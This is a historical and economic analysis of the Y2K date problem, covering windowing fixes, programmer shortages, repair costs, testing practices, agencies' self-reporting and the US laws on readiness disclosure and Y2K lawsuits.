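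Other figures measure different things. Ericson's list gives 56% to 66%, but for commercial packages. An analyst at the consultancy Giga said that roughly 90% of companies had used some form of windowing. That could be true for almost any share of repairs, because a company that repaired a thousand programs counts even if it used windowing in only one. Windowing seems to have been very common and was probably the most popular repair, but the 80% figure is best treated as a guess.

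Even if the 80% figure was accurate, it would not show how many systems were due to fail in 2020. New Scientist described 1920 to 2020 as the standard window, and an engineer it interviewed thought programmers had chosen it because its midpoint is 1970, the year from which many computers count time. Yet the Senate committee's example used a pivot of 50, and IBM's used 61. If 80% of repaired computers had used a pivot of 20 and had still been running, the failures in January 2020 would have been far worse than a few broken meters and cash registers.

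### A loan against later budgets

Dylan Mulvin of the London School of Economics, whom O'Gara also quotes, called windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it postponed the problem. That seems too harsh, since the alternative in 1999 was often an unfinished expansion to four-digit years, which could corrupt every file it touched.

Postponing a cost can also save money. Suppose expanding a system's dates costs $100,000, while a window costs $30,000 but the owner must still pay the $100,000 twenty years later. At a 5% return, the owner needs to set aside about $38,000 now to cover the later bill, so the window costs about $68,000 in total. If there is a 50% chance that the owner will scrap the system before then, the expected cost falls to about $49,000.

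Windowing postpones the full repair, so someone has to remember to finish it. Dorobek (1999), in *Windowing could make Y2K linger*, interviewed US officials and contractors about this about ten weeks before the rollover. Some expected agencies to replace the windowed systems before the windows ran out. Don Arnold, of the contractor Wang Federal Systems, replied that people had made the same prediction about the original two-digit programs. A House staff member warned that Congress would be reluctant to pay for more date repairs after the rollover. Kathleen Adams, a former systems official at the Social Security Administration, thought data exchanges might cause trouble but did not "think it is going to be a big deal".

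Adams has been closer to the truth so far, judging by the failures that became public. But Arnold's worry applied to organizations that kept no record of their windows, though keeping one would have cost little. The US Department of Agriculture kept a database showing which of its systems had a windowed repair and what years each window covered, so a later manager could plan replacements. In organizations without such a record, the only documentation was three lines of code in a program that few people would read again. The manager who had saved the money in 1999 would probably be gone when the window closed, leaving no one responsible for the deferred cost.

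Buying software from a vendor made it even less clear who was responsible for the end date. New York's transport department depended on Flowbird to know about the end date in its meters. Splunk found its fault in time to tell customers to patch before 1 January, but its repair was another short extension. The new pattern also accepted two-digit years beginning with 2, so it will start rejecting valid two-digit years again in 2030. The same file had a second limit, on dates written as a count of seconds since 1970, that was due to be reached in September 2020. The replacement pattern in Splunk's notice extended that limit only to 14 November 2023.

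Windowing did reduce the danger of correlated failure. The original fault gave millions of programs the same deadline. Repairs with different pivots spread the deadlines over decades, so fewer systems would fail together and engineers could deal with them a few at a time. But the spread also meant that no later date would attract the money and attention that 2000 did.

Systems that still rely on a 28-year shift will run out of usable years at the end of 2027. IBM i, IBM's operating system for business computers, reads two-digit years as 1940 to 2039, and in 2022 the company added the option of moving the window to 1970 to 2069. The later window gives customers another thirty years, but it would turn a 1965 birth date stored with a two-digit year into one in 2065.

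## Who did the repairs and what they cost

Programmers' time was scarce in the late 1990s, which helps explain the appeal of a three-line windowing routine. People who could read old COBOL programs were the hardest to find, because newer programmers had learned C and other languages while many payrolls, pensions and bank accounts still ran on COBOL. Dan Lohrmann, then chief information officer of Michigan's technology department, had a team of 200 and told IT Brew that upgrading COBOL code was "probably 90% of our problem".

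### A minute a line

*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department report, cites an estimate that the Union Pacific railroad would need 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year, to convert its 7,000 COBOL programs. These contained 12 million lines of code, so the estimate works out to one minute a line. The Social Security Administration expected to spend 300 employee-years on 30 million lines, according to Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* (1995). At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 1.2 minutes a line. Most lines had nothing to do with dates, but someone still had to determine which ones did.

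The year 2000 deadline was fixed, so companies short of programmers could not postpone the repairs as they usually could other projects. Every other employer also needed the same people in the same few years. Jones (1998) warned in *The Euro, the Year 2000, and the Software Personnel Shortage* that the euro would make the shortage worse, since European banks had to revise their systems for it by January 1999.

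### Raises, bonuses and recalled retirees

In Washington Technology's *Who Will Fix the Year 2000 Problem?* (1996), the editor of a Y2K jobs website expected programmers' salaries, especially those of COBOL programmers, to rise by 50% to 100% within a few years. Experienced Y2K managers were already signing three-year contracts at $120,000 to $200,000 a year. Viasoft, a company that sold Y2K services, made its freelancers promise not to take what it taught them to a competitor. A veteran COBOL programmer quoted in *Programmers in the Driver's Seat* recalled being "dirt at the bottom of the barrel" only a few years before.

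Actual pay is harder to establish. In early 1998 the consultancy Mercer surveyed the pay of 283 newly hired Y2K staff at ten large consulting firms. Four of the ten offered signing bonuses, and retention bonuses averaged 8% of base salary, Springfield Business Journal reported. An executive at a Texas state agency told Government Technology that the same amount of programming now cost 30% more and that the agency was 18% short of staff. The 8% bonuses and the 30% increase are both well below a doubling of pay, but the bonuses came on top of salaries that may already have risen, and the Texas agency was recruiting in Austin during a boom.

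Governments could rarely match private salaries, so they changed their employment rules. Washington Technology (1997) describes American states relaxing limits on overtime, easing promotion to senior grades and removing legal barriers to rehiring retired employees. The Internal Revenue Service offered its programmers retention allowances, promotions and assurances of job security, according to Government Executive (1998). Few outsiders could replace these programmers, who knew the agency's 90,000 separate applications.

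A retired federal employee who returned to work normally lost part of the new salary or the pension. From March 1998 until the end of March 2000, the government's personnel office let agencies waive that reduction for Y2K work. Agencies could also pay retention allowances of up to 25% of salary to people they expected to lose. In October 1998 Congress raised the annual cap on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers from 65,000 to 115,000 for two years. The increase applied to every skilled occupation, so it reflects general demand for technical staff more than demand for Y2K repairs.

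In the same month, GAO reported that 13 of 24 large federal agencies and 10 of 41 smaller bodies were worried about finding or keeping staff. The Farm Services Agency had lost 7% of its technology staff in six months. But most of the evidence was anecdotal, and agencies blamed staffing for delays to only six systems, including a three-month delay to one at the State Department. The Department of Defense and the Social Security Administration, which both had enormous amounts of code, reported no staffing problems. In April 1999, *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for Congress, stated that a shortage of programmers "has not been widely reported" (Nunno, 1999).

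The predicted shortage of programmers caused few missed deadlines. Higher pay and returning retirees increased the supply of programmers, while windowing and the decision to repair only critical systems reduced the work. A shortage can also lower the quality of repairs without delaying them. GAO mentions one small housing organization that settled for less skilled contractors because it could not afford the ones it wanted. Nobody could measure how common this was. The Computing Research Association found the data on technology workers too limited to assess shortages by occupation.

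### Sending the code abroad

Companies also sent code to programmers in other countries, especially India. Source code was easy to send, and a programmer could apply a rule for repairing dates without knowing much about the customer's business. Typically, a small team at the customer's site inventoried the programs and divided them into batches. The team had to divide them carefully, because programs that shared a file needed the same pivot year. A larger team in India searched each batch, changed the date code, tested it and sent it back. The customer then had to test the repaired programs with its own data and its other systems.

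The attraction of sending repairs offshore was the lower price. *Costs of Y2K*, an undated lecture slide, puts repairs at $3 to $5 per line of code and suggests that sending the routine work to India or the Philippines would lower the cost dramatically, but it does not estimate the saving.

Indian firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys took on Y2K work. Indian firms were exporting software before the rush, and their exports kept growing after the repairs ended, so popular histories often overstate Y2K's role by crediting it with launching the country's software industry. More plausibly, Y2K gave these firms a chance to prove themselves to Western customers on dull work with a firm deadline, and some of those customers came back with other projects.

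Outside programmers, foreign or domestic, also created a security risk. Someone with permission to change thousands of lines of code could copy confidential data or leave a hidden way into the system, and a tester looking for date errors would probably not notice. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote in February 2000 that nearly every company and public body had opened its systems to outsiders to some degree. GAO had just criticized the Federal Aviation Administration for letting people who were not US citizens work on systems critical to air safety. The committee did not know whether anyone had abused that access. Checking would have meant rereading the repaired code, almost as much work as the original search.

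### From four dollars a line to pennies

Managers usually estimated repair costs by the line, and a common rule of thumb was a dollar a line. That fits the labor estimates of one minute a line if a programmer costs $60 an hour. The Social Security Administration's figure in 1995 was 30 to 40 cents. For 30 million lines, that is $9 million to $12 million, or $30,000 to $40,000 for each of its 300 employee-years. The agency seems to have counted little more than its own employees' salaries, while the higher figures allowed for contractors' rates. *Calculating the cost of year-2000 compliance* (Kappelman, Fent et al., 1998) describes the cost as "highly situational".

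Many later accounts of Y2K claim that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that automated tools then cut this to a few pennies, even though a shortage of programmers had been expected to push it above $4 by 1998. *Y2K*, a blog post on lessons for AI alignment, quotes the claim from Martyn Thomas's 2017 lecture. Thomas's wording closely follows the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which seems to be where the claim began. That passage in the report does not name the forecaster or any project that paid pennies.

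According to the center, code-checking programs that had not existed in 1998 greatly sped up repairs and testing in 1999. But the average cost of all the repairs must have been more than a few pennies a line. Gartner had estimated that the world had 575 billion lines of code. At three cents a line, repairing all of it would have cost about $17 billion, less than the United States alone spent in 1997.

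The low price probably covered only the automated change to the code, or applied only to organizations that started late. Brown and Campbell report expert estimates that testing took up to half of the total cost. If a line cost a dollar in total, testing would have cost up to 50 cents even if a tool made the repair itself free. Nunno also wrote in April 1999 that people still had to do most of the work.

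Late starters also saved money by using other organizations' test results. Once engineers had established which power station controllers or telephone switches did not use the year, other utilities did not have to repeat the tests. The early starters that had paid for those tests were often the organizations that depended most on computers and faced the greatest risk from waiting.

### Adding up the bill

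The most famous cost figure, roughly $600 billion worldwide, was a forecast that Gartner made by multiplying its 575 billion lines of code by $1.10 per line. In Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996), Charles Billingsley of Input, a rival research firm, objected that about 80% of date routines were never used in calculations and needed no repair, which would cut the bill to $120 billion. Gartner's Bruce Hall replied that companies would still have to pay to find out which routines were harmless. One client had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines of code, and perhaps 75% of those routines needed repair.

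Hall was right that searching cost money whether or not it found a fault. But Input's own forecast of $56 billion and Gartner's of $600 billion were both far from most later estimates. Forecasts of the federal government's costs reached $25 billion in 1995 and later $30 billion, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ultimately counted $8.34 billion.

The table compares the main estimates of what organizations spent. Most come from the Senate committee's final report. John Koskinen gave his figure at a press conference on the morning of 1 January 2000, as reported in Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999).

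| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | US federal government | 8.34 |
| Commerce Department | All US spending, 1995–2001 | About 100 |
| Gartner | All US spending | 150–225 |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm | United States | 134 |
| IDC | Worldwide, including the United States | 320 |
| Koskinen | Worldwide, half of it in the United States | 200 |
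| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organizations worldwide | 200 |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | 500 |

The Commerce Department's figure has the clearest basis. Analysts at the Federal Reserve used companies' financial filings to estimate private spending of $50 billion for 1998 to 2000, and added $10 billion for the federal government and $5 billion for states and localities. IDC separately surveyed more than 2,000 organizations and estimated $114 billion for 1995 to 2001. IDC's annual figures for 1998 to 2000 total $66 billion, close to the Federal Reserve's $65 billion, although both estimates relied on organizations to decide what counted as Y2K spending. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the total was at least $50 billion and unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

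The worldwide totals are much less reliable. Koskinen's figure leaves $100 billion for all other countries, and IDC's leaves $186 billion. If the United States spent $100 billion to $134 billion, the *Newsweek* total would leave $366 billion to $400 billion for other countries. The estimates differ mostly on spending outside the United States, in countries where, as the Senate committee admitted, even the level of automation was poorly known.

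### Replacements that were due anyway

New equipment was the hardest accounting problem. If a company replaced a $1 million system in 1999 that it had planned to replace in 2001, a survey may record the full $1 million as Y2K spending. But the company would have spent that money two years later anyway, so at a 5% return, buying early cost it about $93,000. For such purchases, an estimate that includes the full price can be more than ten times as high as one that includes only the cost of buying early.

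Companies had several reasons to buy new systems instead of repairing old ones. Vendors such as SAP and Oracle offered packages that could replace old mainframe programs. Accounting rules made companies charge the cost of repairs to a single year but let them spread the cost of a new system over its useful life. Thomas also recalled suppliers refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to spend Y2K money on needless upgrades that fixed no date fault.

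The Senate committee noted that much Y2K spending came out of existing technology budgets, and the Commerce Department accepted that some of it brought forward purchases that companies would have made eventually. Neither estimated how much. On the other hand, IDC's $114 billion left out legal fees and chips in equipment other than computers, and the Federal Reserve analysts thought their method might understate private spending. Some companies also delayed other purchases in late 1999 to avoid disturbing systems they had already tested.

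A total that includes every new machine overstates what the date fault cost, because some of those purchases would have made sense anyway. But having to buy in 1999 rather than 2001 could still hurt a company. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the American Northwest, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other hardware as part of its Y2K work. It filed for bankruptcy protection soon after the rollover, blaming slow sales and the unexpected cost of its Y2K repairs.

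## Testing and proving that systems were ready

Whether an organization repaired a system or bought a new one, it still had to test the result. In 1997 GAO told federal agencies that testing could take more than a year and over half of their Y2K budgets. Testing was the fourth phase of GAO's five-phase model, which all federal agencies followed:

1. Awareness: win the support of senior managers and set up a Y2K team.
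2. Assessment: list the systems and rank them by importance.
3. Renovation: repair, replace or retire them.
4. Validation: test them.
5. Implementation: put them back to work, sometimes running the old and new versions side by side for a while.

OMB wanted agencies to finish renovation by September 1998 and validation by January 1999. That left four months for work that GAO expected to take more than a year, so agencies had to start testing some systems while still repairing others.

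### From one module to a chain of organizations

GAO published a separate testing guide with five steps in November 1998. In the first, test infrastructure, an organization prepares by appointing a test manager, building a test environment and defining "compliant" so that teams mean the same thing when they report success. The US Customs Service, whose program GAO reviewed in March 1999, required systems to handle changes of the system date, calculate correctly with dates, store four-digit years and infer the right century from two-digit ones.

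The other four steps test larger and larger parts of the work. An imaginary pension agency shows what each one adds:

- A unit test runs one module by itself. It can reveal a windowing routine that turns 00 into 1900.
- An integration test runs related modules together. The module that calculates pensions may now write four-digit years, while the module that prints payments still expects two digits. Both could have passed their unit tests.
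- A system acceptance test runs the complete system on its intended hardware and operating system, and the staff who use it take part. It can reveal an operating system that mishandles the date, or a payment run that no longer finishes overnight because the date conversions take too long.
- An end-to-end test follows a pension from the application form to the pensioner's bank account, through every organization's systems. It can reveal that the bank's software uses a different pivot year.

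Systems that worked individually did not necessarily work together, but many people assumed they would. *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, published in Communications of the ACM, lists this assumption among the false statements programmers used to declare success.

Repairs could also break something that had worked before. IBM therefore advised customers to rerun their old tests after a change, and to put the same data through the old and new versions of a program and compare the results. The comparison saved testers from working out the correct results themselves, but only for dates the old program handled correctly. They still had to work out many of the expected results for 2000.

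End-to-end tests were the hardest to arrange because every partner had to agree on the procedure, the data and the schedule. The Department of Defense had 2,038 critical systems and could not test every combination. GAO's *Defense Computers* (June 1999) explains that military commanders instead chose a "thin line" for each task, meaning the smallest set of systems that could perform it. NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, needed 65 systems to give warning of an attack. This focused testing where a failure would matter most, but a thin-line test could not show whether systems outside the line were ready.

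In October, a second GAO report titled *Defense Computers* (1999) found that the department had no test plans for 31 of its 263 critical communications systems. The department replied that it had since tested 14 of them and that 9 did not process dates. It could not test another 4 in a year-2000 environment for reasons of safety, security or operational necessity, so the rollover would be their first full test.

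### A month in the year 2000

A clock-forward test sets a system's clock to a future date to see how it behaves. IBM's guide includes a detailed account of one that its own mainframe testers carried out in 1996:

1. They isolated the test system. Its data was partly on 192 disk volumes that other systems shared, so they copied what they needed to private disks. They also backed up everything and turned off the software that automatically deleted old files.
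2. They set the clock to 28 December 1999. Starting a few days early gave them records dated 1999 to use later in the test.
3. They ran a workload of 9,000 users across midnight, which they had arranged to fall at noon so that nobody had to stay up. Half an hour before, they shut down the databases on one machine properly. Fifteen minutes before, they deliberately crashed those on another. Both sets restarted in 2000, and the crashed databases recovered from logs written in 1999.
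4. They moved the clock to 28 February 2000 and checked that the next day was 29 February.
5. They moved it to 29 December 2000 and let it run into 2001. This tested the 366th day of the year, the kind of day that had shut down the aluminium plant in 1996.
6. They set the clock back to 1996 and restored most of the data from the backups.

The testers ran the systems for about a month with the clocks set ahead and found few faults, although one file-sharing product would not start with the date set to 2000 until they installed a fix. IBM warned customers not to take much comfort from this result, because the test had covered mainly system software and IBM expected most of the trouble in programs that customers had written themselves.

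Testers had to do more than move the clock forward, because a program running in 1999 might handle dates in 2000, and one running in 2000 might handle dates in 1999. IBM recommended testing with the clock set before the rollover and again after it, using data from both periods each time. Personal computers also needed a test with the power off, since a clock that advanced correctly with the power on might not do so with it off. The tester set the clock to 23:58 on 31 December 1999, switched the machine off, waited until after midnight and switched it on again.

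The test itself could do a lot of damage. Passwords, user accounts and software licenses could expire as soon as testers moved the date forward, which might lock them out of their own system. A computer set to delete files after a year would delete everything from before 1999. A company that tested in July could trigger its year-end accounting with five months of data missing.

Contamination of live data was harder to undo. If a test system was still connected to working systems, transactions dated 2000 could get into real accounts. IBM's testers compared their system to a black hole, which dates could enter but must not leave. Some of their networked computers kept returning to 1996 because they took the time from a server whose clock nobody had moved forward. Setting the clock back to the present also caused trouble on one type of IBM machine, where any password changed while the clock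 was in 2000 would then be expired.

A date simulator was safer because it gave a false date to one program while the computer kept the real time. But some programs read the hardware clock directly, so they still got the real date.

These side effects made a failed test difficult to interpret. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight reported that a 1993 NORAD test that set clocks forward ended in a total system blackout. The cause could have been a date fault, an expired license, or a jump in the clock that would never happen in normal use, and NORAD had six years before 2000 to find out which.

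Passing a test was also limited evidence that a system was ready. Communications of the ACM quotes the software engineer Harlan Mills: "Planned testing is a source of anecdotes, not data." A programmer who had overlooked a case during the repair could easily overlook it again when planning the test.

### Agencies' reports on themselves

Customers, regulators and Congress could rarely repeat these tests, so they needed other evidence that a system was ready. The easiest to get was the organization's own word. In November 1998 the Commerce Department reported that 367 of its 458 critical systems, or 80%, were compliant. For *Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status* (1999), the department's Office of Inspector General checked 14 systems that an earlier departmental report had listed as compliant.

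The auditors could not confirm that 3 of the 14 systems were compliant, mainly because nobody had tested them thoroughly with dates after 1999. One of these controlled export licenses and used years extensively. For 8 of the 14, the department had very little documentation of any testing. Five were not critical, and one supposedly critical system had not run since 1995. Of the 11 systems that the auditors accepted as compliant, 10 had needed little or no repair. The sample was small, but it suggests that the 80% figure made progress look better than it was, since the hardest repairs could all be in the remaining 20%.

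The Internal Revenue Service had similar trouble despite a more elaborate reporting system. Its Y2K office summarized projects' status reports in a one-page "dashboard" that marked each project green if it was less than 5% late, yellow if it was 5% to 15% late and red if it was later than that. At least 22 of 66 minicomputer systems, including 12 critical ones, missed their deadline of 31 January 1999 and should have been marked red. *The Internal Revenue Service’s Oversight of the Year 2000 Conversion Can Be Strengthened* (1999), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that they appeared as green or yellow because project offices had extended many of the deadlines. In a separate check, 28 of 125 files on data exchanges with banks and other outside organizations had at least one milestone wrongly marked as complete. The Y2K office did not verify the information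 it received, and managers did not consider that part of its job.

Congress got much of its information from the same kind of reports. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, issued report cards that graded federal agencies on their progress. The grades drew on the agencies' quarterly reports and on follow-up work by the subcommittee's staff and GAO. According to the House committee, the government overall received an F and then a D in the two quarters before October 1998. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported no passing grade on any of the first six report cards.

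In late 1998, OMB rated agencies more leniently than Horn did, classing 11 of 24 major agencies as making satisfactory progress. Like Horn, it relied on what the agencies reported. Horn's grades were easier for the public to understand, and a failing grade embarrassed an agency in a way that a place in OMB's middle tier did not.

The House committee projected that only 66% of critical federal systems would be compliant by March 1999 if progress continued at its mid-1998 rate. But agencies reported that 61% were compliant by November 1998, and the Department of Defense reported 88% compliance for its own critical systems by June 1999. Agencies had clearly sped up, but because they reported their own progress, it is unclear how much of the gain came from actual work rather than changes in reporting.

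### Letters from suppliers

An organization could test the software it had bought, but most suppliers would not let it read the source code. GAO therefore told agencies to review suppliers' warranties as well. Companies also wrote to their suppliers asking for a readiness disclosure, a statement of how well the supplier's systems could handle the year 2000.

The replies were often of little use because a clear promise could become evidence in a lawsuit if the product failed. A careful lawyer would prefer a sentence about what the company expected or intended. Congress passed a law in October 1998 to make statements about readiness less risky, but a supplier could still be vague.

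Suppliers also relied on each other. A telephone company needs electricity, and a power company needs telephone lines to run its network. Each could honestly write to customers that it would be ready if its suppliers were. A hospital could receive both reassuring letters and still have no evidence that anyone had tested the two networks together.

Even when each supplier's letter was likely to be right, a company that relied on many suppliers had only weak assurance that all the letters were right. If a factory depends on 20 suppliers and each letter has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36% (0.95²⁰), assuming independent errors.

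Finally, a supplier's letter described a product only as it was on the day of writing. The supplier might discover a fault a month later, or introduce one in an update. Outdated answers could also be too pessimistic. Other countries came through the rollover better than the Senate committee had expected. The committee's final report says this was partly because current information had been hard to get and observers had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999.

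### Outside inspection

A regulator could demand evidence and punish an organization that had none. American bank regulators sent examiners to the banks they supervised and rated each bank's Y2K work as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. They supervised banks with poor ratings more closely and issued formal orders against some banks. Examiners mainly reviewed plans and test results and did not search the code, so they could miss a fault that the bank's own tests had missed. But a bank that expected an examiner to ask for its test results had good reason to keep them. Most of the systems sampled at the Commerce Department apparently lacked such results.

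In independent verification, a contractor or a separate team inspected the repaired code, often with an automated tool. CFO's *Testing the Code* (1999) reports Gartner's forecast that a typical repair project would correct 1,000 to 1,500 errors per 100,000 lines and leave 10 to 100 that programmers had missed or introduced during the repair.

Two federal agencies had results to compare with that forecast. At Customs, the verifier had analyzed 84% of the mainframe code by January 1999 and found 0.7 errors per 10,000 lines. Customs had over 20 million lines, so the analyzed share contained roughly 1,200 errors after it had already been repaired and tested. Route Fifty's *FAA and GSA do some final date code testing* (1999) reports that the contractor Primeon found 13 errors in 1.8 million lines at the Federal Aviation Administration.

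| Code | Lines checked | Errors found | Errors per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | About 17 million | About 1,200 | 7 |
| Federal Aviation Administration, one system | 300,000 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Federal Aviation Administration, other code | 1.5 million | 3 | 0.2 |
| Gartner's forecast | Typical repaired code | | 10–100 |

All three results were better than Gartner's forecast. The errors also varied in importance. An aviation official said the errors Primeon found were all in support software, such as tools for aligning screens. The Customs tool looked for conflicting date formats and departures from the agency's windowing rules, some of which might never have caused a failure.

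Federal code in general was probably worse than these results indicate. GAO had singled out Customs for its effective controls, and Primeon considered the aviation agency's repairs as good as or better than those of some private companies. An agency that had kept no test records had less reason to ask a contractor to count its errors.

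## US laws on disclosure and lawsuits

Suppliers sent vague letters about their readiness partly because a clear letter could hurt them in court. If a factory tested a controller that hundreds of other plants also used, publishing the result would save those plants a test, but any of them might sue if the result was wrong. From its first hearing, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem heard that companies hesitated to share such information because they feared lawsuits.

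Competitors who pooled their results also had to consider antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude. The Justice Department had already indicated that merely sharing Y2K solutions was legal, as Clinton noted in his *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). But that opinion did not bind the courts, and private companies could also sue under antitrust law.

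Congress passed two laws to limit liability related to the Y2K problem. The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which Clinton signed on 19 October 1998, applied to organizations' statements about the problem. The *Y2K Act*, which he signed on 20 July 1999, applied to Y2K failures.

### Protection for statements

The 1998 Act distinguished "year 2000 statements" from "readiness disclosures". A year 2000 statement was almost anything one party told another about date processing, in speech or in writing, such as a plan, a test result or a comment on someone else's product. A readiness disclosure was a written statement that an organization issued or approved about its own systems, products or services and clearly labeled as a readiness disclosure.

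The label mattered most when a company admitted a fault. Suppose a vendor told its customers in a labeled letter that its payroll program miscalculated dates after 1999. A customer who sued over the program generally could not use the letter to prove the fault and needed other evidence, such as its own test. The customer could still use the letter to argue that the vendor was refusing to honor its contract, and a judge could set the rule aside in cases of bad faith or fraud.

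A different protection covered mistaken reassurances, whether or not they carried the label. If a vendor wrote that a program was ready and it was not, a customer who sued over that statement had to show that it was important, and that the vendor knew it was false, meant to deceive or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The customer also needed "clear and convincing" evidence, whereas in most civil cases a plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. So a vendor that made an honest mistake, even a careless one, would not be liable for the statement.

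The Act also made it safer to pass information on. A trade association could republish its members' test results without checking them if it disclosed that it hadn't checked them and did not know they were false. Organizations could add the label to statements they had made since January 1996 if they notified the recipients, or posted a notice online, within 45 days. In most disputes over whether a company had adequately notified customers of a date problem, a notice on its Y2K website was enough, except in suits over injury or serious property damage.

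Until July 2001, competitors were also exempt from antitrust law for work done solely to prevent or correct Y2K failures or to share information about them. They still could not fix prices, divide up a market or boycott anyone.

Regulators could still use any statement in enforcement, and consumers could still sue over what a seller had told them in an advertisement or sales pitch. The Act protected the sales claims of companies selling Y2K repair services only if they warned customers that it might reduce the customers' legal rights. A readiness statement did not normally change a contract or warranty, so a customer with a firm warranty could still enforce it.

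Burton warned in *The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* that the law might encourage companies to spread misinformation and leave those who relied on it with little redress. The Act did shift losses from careless statements onto the companies that relied on them. But without it, companies often sent letters too vague to rely on, and under the Act a customer who needed certainty could still ask for a warranty.

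### Candid answers, but no duty to give them

The 1998 Act did not require disclosure. In January 1999, GAO noted that the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion still lacked information on railroads, health care and local law enforcement. GAO suggested that the Council consider proposing mandatory disclosure if industry associations could not collect the data voluntarily. The Council's later reports covered rail, health care providers and 911 services, although no general law required disclosure.

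The Act made it safer for companies to answer surveys. A federal agency could designate a survey as a special Y2K request, which exempted the answers from freedom-of-information requests. Nobody could pass the answers to a third party or use them in a civil suit without the company's consent, although an investigator who obtained the same facts independently could still use them.

John Koskinen, the Council's chair, told a House hearing in November 1999 that this confidentiality made candid answers much more likely. He also said that some companies had reported being behind their industry's goals (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). This is good evidence that not everyone was exaggerating, though it does not show how many were. Koskinen also had a stake in the law, which the administration had proposed.

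One drawback of this confidentiality was that a hospital could not learn its own power company's answers from the Council unless the company agreed. Otherwise, it could learn only about the electricity industry's overall progress.

### What listed companies had to tell investors

Publicly traded companies had less choice about disclosure, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, already required them to disclose anything likely to have a material effect on their business. At first, few applied this requirement to Y2K. Only 10% of annual reports filed in the first four months of 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000". The share rose to 25% of quarterly reports after SEC staff issued guidance in October 1997, and to 70% of annual reports after they revised it in January 1998.

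Many of these mentions contained little detail, so on 29 July 1998 the Commission itself issued the *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998). A company had to discuss Y2K if it had not finished assessing the problem, or if the consequences would be material should it make no repairs. The second condition meant that companies could not stay silent just because they expected their repairs to work. Companies also had to assume that important suppliers would not be ready unless those suppliers had given written assurances.

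A company that met either condition had to describe its state of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. The risks had to include the "most reasonably likely worst case", which excluded both overly optimistic scenarios and societal collapse.

The SEC told companies that the price of a replacement system usually counted as a Y2K cost, even if they had only brought forward a planned purchase. The Federal Reserve analysts behind the Commerce Department's estimate of what Y2K repairs cost the United States relied on these companies' filings, so their figure for private spending may be too high.

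The SEC (1999) compared what 349 companies had disclosed before and after the July 1998 statement.

| Subject | Reports for the end of 1997 | Reports for September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of computer systems | 76% | 98% |
| Exposure to suppliers and other third parties | 32% | 87% |
| Expected completion dates | 6% | 74% |
| Worst-case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Future repair costs | 19% | 60% |
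| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |
| Repair of embedded and other non-computer systems | 18% | 58% |

Some of this increase would have happened anyway as 2000 approached. The sample also left out companies that had not mentioned Y2K, and SEC staff wrote to 973 of them in December 1998. Still, the rise from 0% to 68% in nine months suggests that companies would describe a worst case when a regulator specifically asked for one.

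Increased disclosure about Y2K was not always informative. All 50 of the largest investment fund groups discussed it in their prospectuses, but mostly in generic terms, and 82% said they relied on assurances from the firms that ran their systems.

Brokers had to file a separate readiness form by 31 August 1998. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which supervised them, sent over 1,500 letters to firms that had not complied. By 22 September, 195 firms still had not filed, according to NASD's *Y2000 Update* (1998). The SEC then brought its first Y2K disclosure cases, against brokers that had failed to file all or part of the form.

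The 1998 Act did not protect SEC filings in securities suits. Companies relied instead on a safe harbor in a 1995 law, which shielded them from liability for certain forecasts, such as a prediction that testing would finish in June. A forecast qualified if it came with specific warnings about what could go wrong and the company did not know it was false. The safe harbor did not cover claims that testing had already finished.

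### Limits on suits over failures

Protecting companies' statements did not shield them from lawsuits if their systems failed. The Senate Special Committee feared a "litigation domino effect", in which one company's failure would make its customers break their own contracts, and the companies would all sue each other. In 1999 it held a hearing titled *Y2K in the Courts*, with the subtitle "Will we be capsized by a wave of litigation?" IT World Canada reported that some legal experts put the possible cost of lawsuits at $1 trillion. That is at least twice any of the estimates of what the world spent on repairs.

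The Y2K Act applied to suits filed after 1 January 1999 over Y2K failures that occurred before 2003. It did not cover claims for personal injury or wrongful death.

A frozen-food wholesaler with 12 employees uses software from a vendor with 200. On 3 January 2000 the software misreads the year and shuts down the cold store. Food worth $40,000 spoils, and the wholesaler loses another $60,000 in profits on orders it cannot process. Its contract with the vendor rules out claims for lost profits but does not mention damaged goods.

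1. The wholesaler has to send a notice before suing. On 10 January it sends a certified letter describing the defect, the loss and the remedy it wants. The Act presumes that the letter arrives seven days later, which gives the vendor 30 days, until 16 February, to reply. If the vendor does not reply, the wholesaler can sue. If the vendor offers a repair or mediation, the wholesaler has to wait another 60 days, until 16 April.
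2. It cannot recover the lost profits. The Act told courts to enforce contract terms strictly, with narrow exceptions under state law. Suing for negligence would not help, because the Act barred negligence claims for purely economic losses unless a contract allowed them.
3. It can claim for the food, which is property other than the software. The jury finds the vendor 60% responsible, the consultant who installed the software 30% and the wholesaler itself 10%. Under proportionate liability each defendant pays only its own share, so the vendor owes $24,000 and the consultant $12,000.
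4. If the consultant is bankrupt, the vendor has to cover 60% of the missing $12,000, or $7,200. If the vendor was reckless, it owes another $3,600. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, the wholesaler could have collected the consultant's entire share from the vendor.

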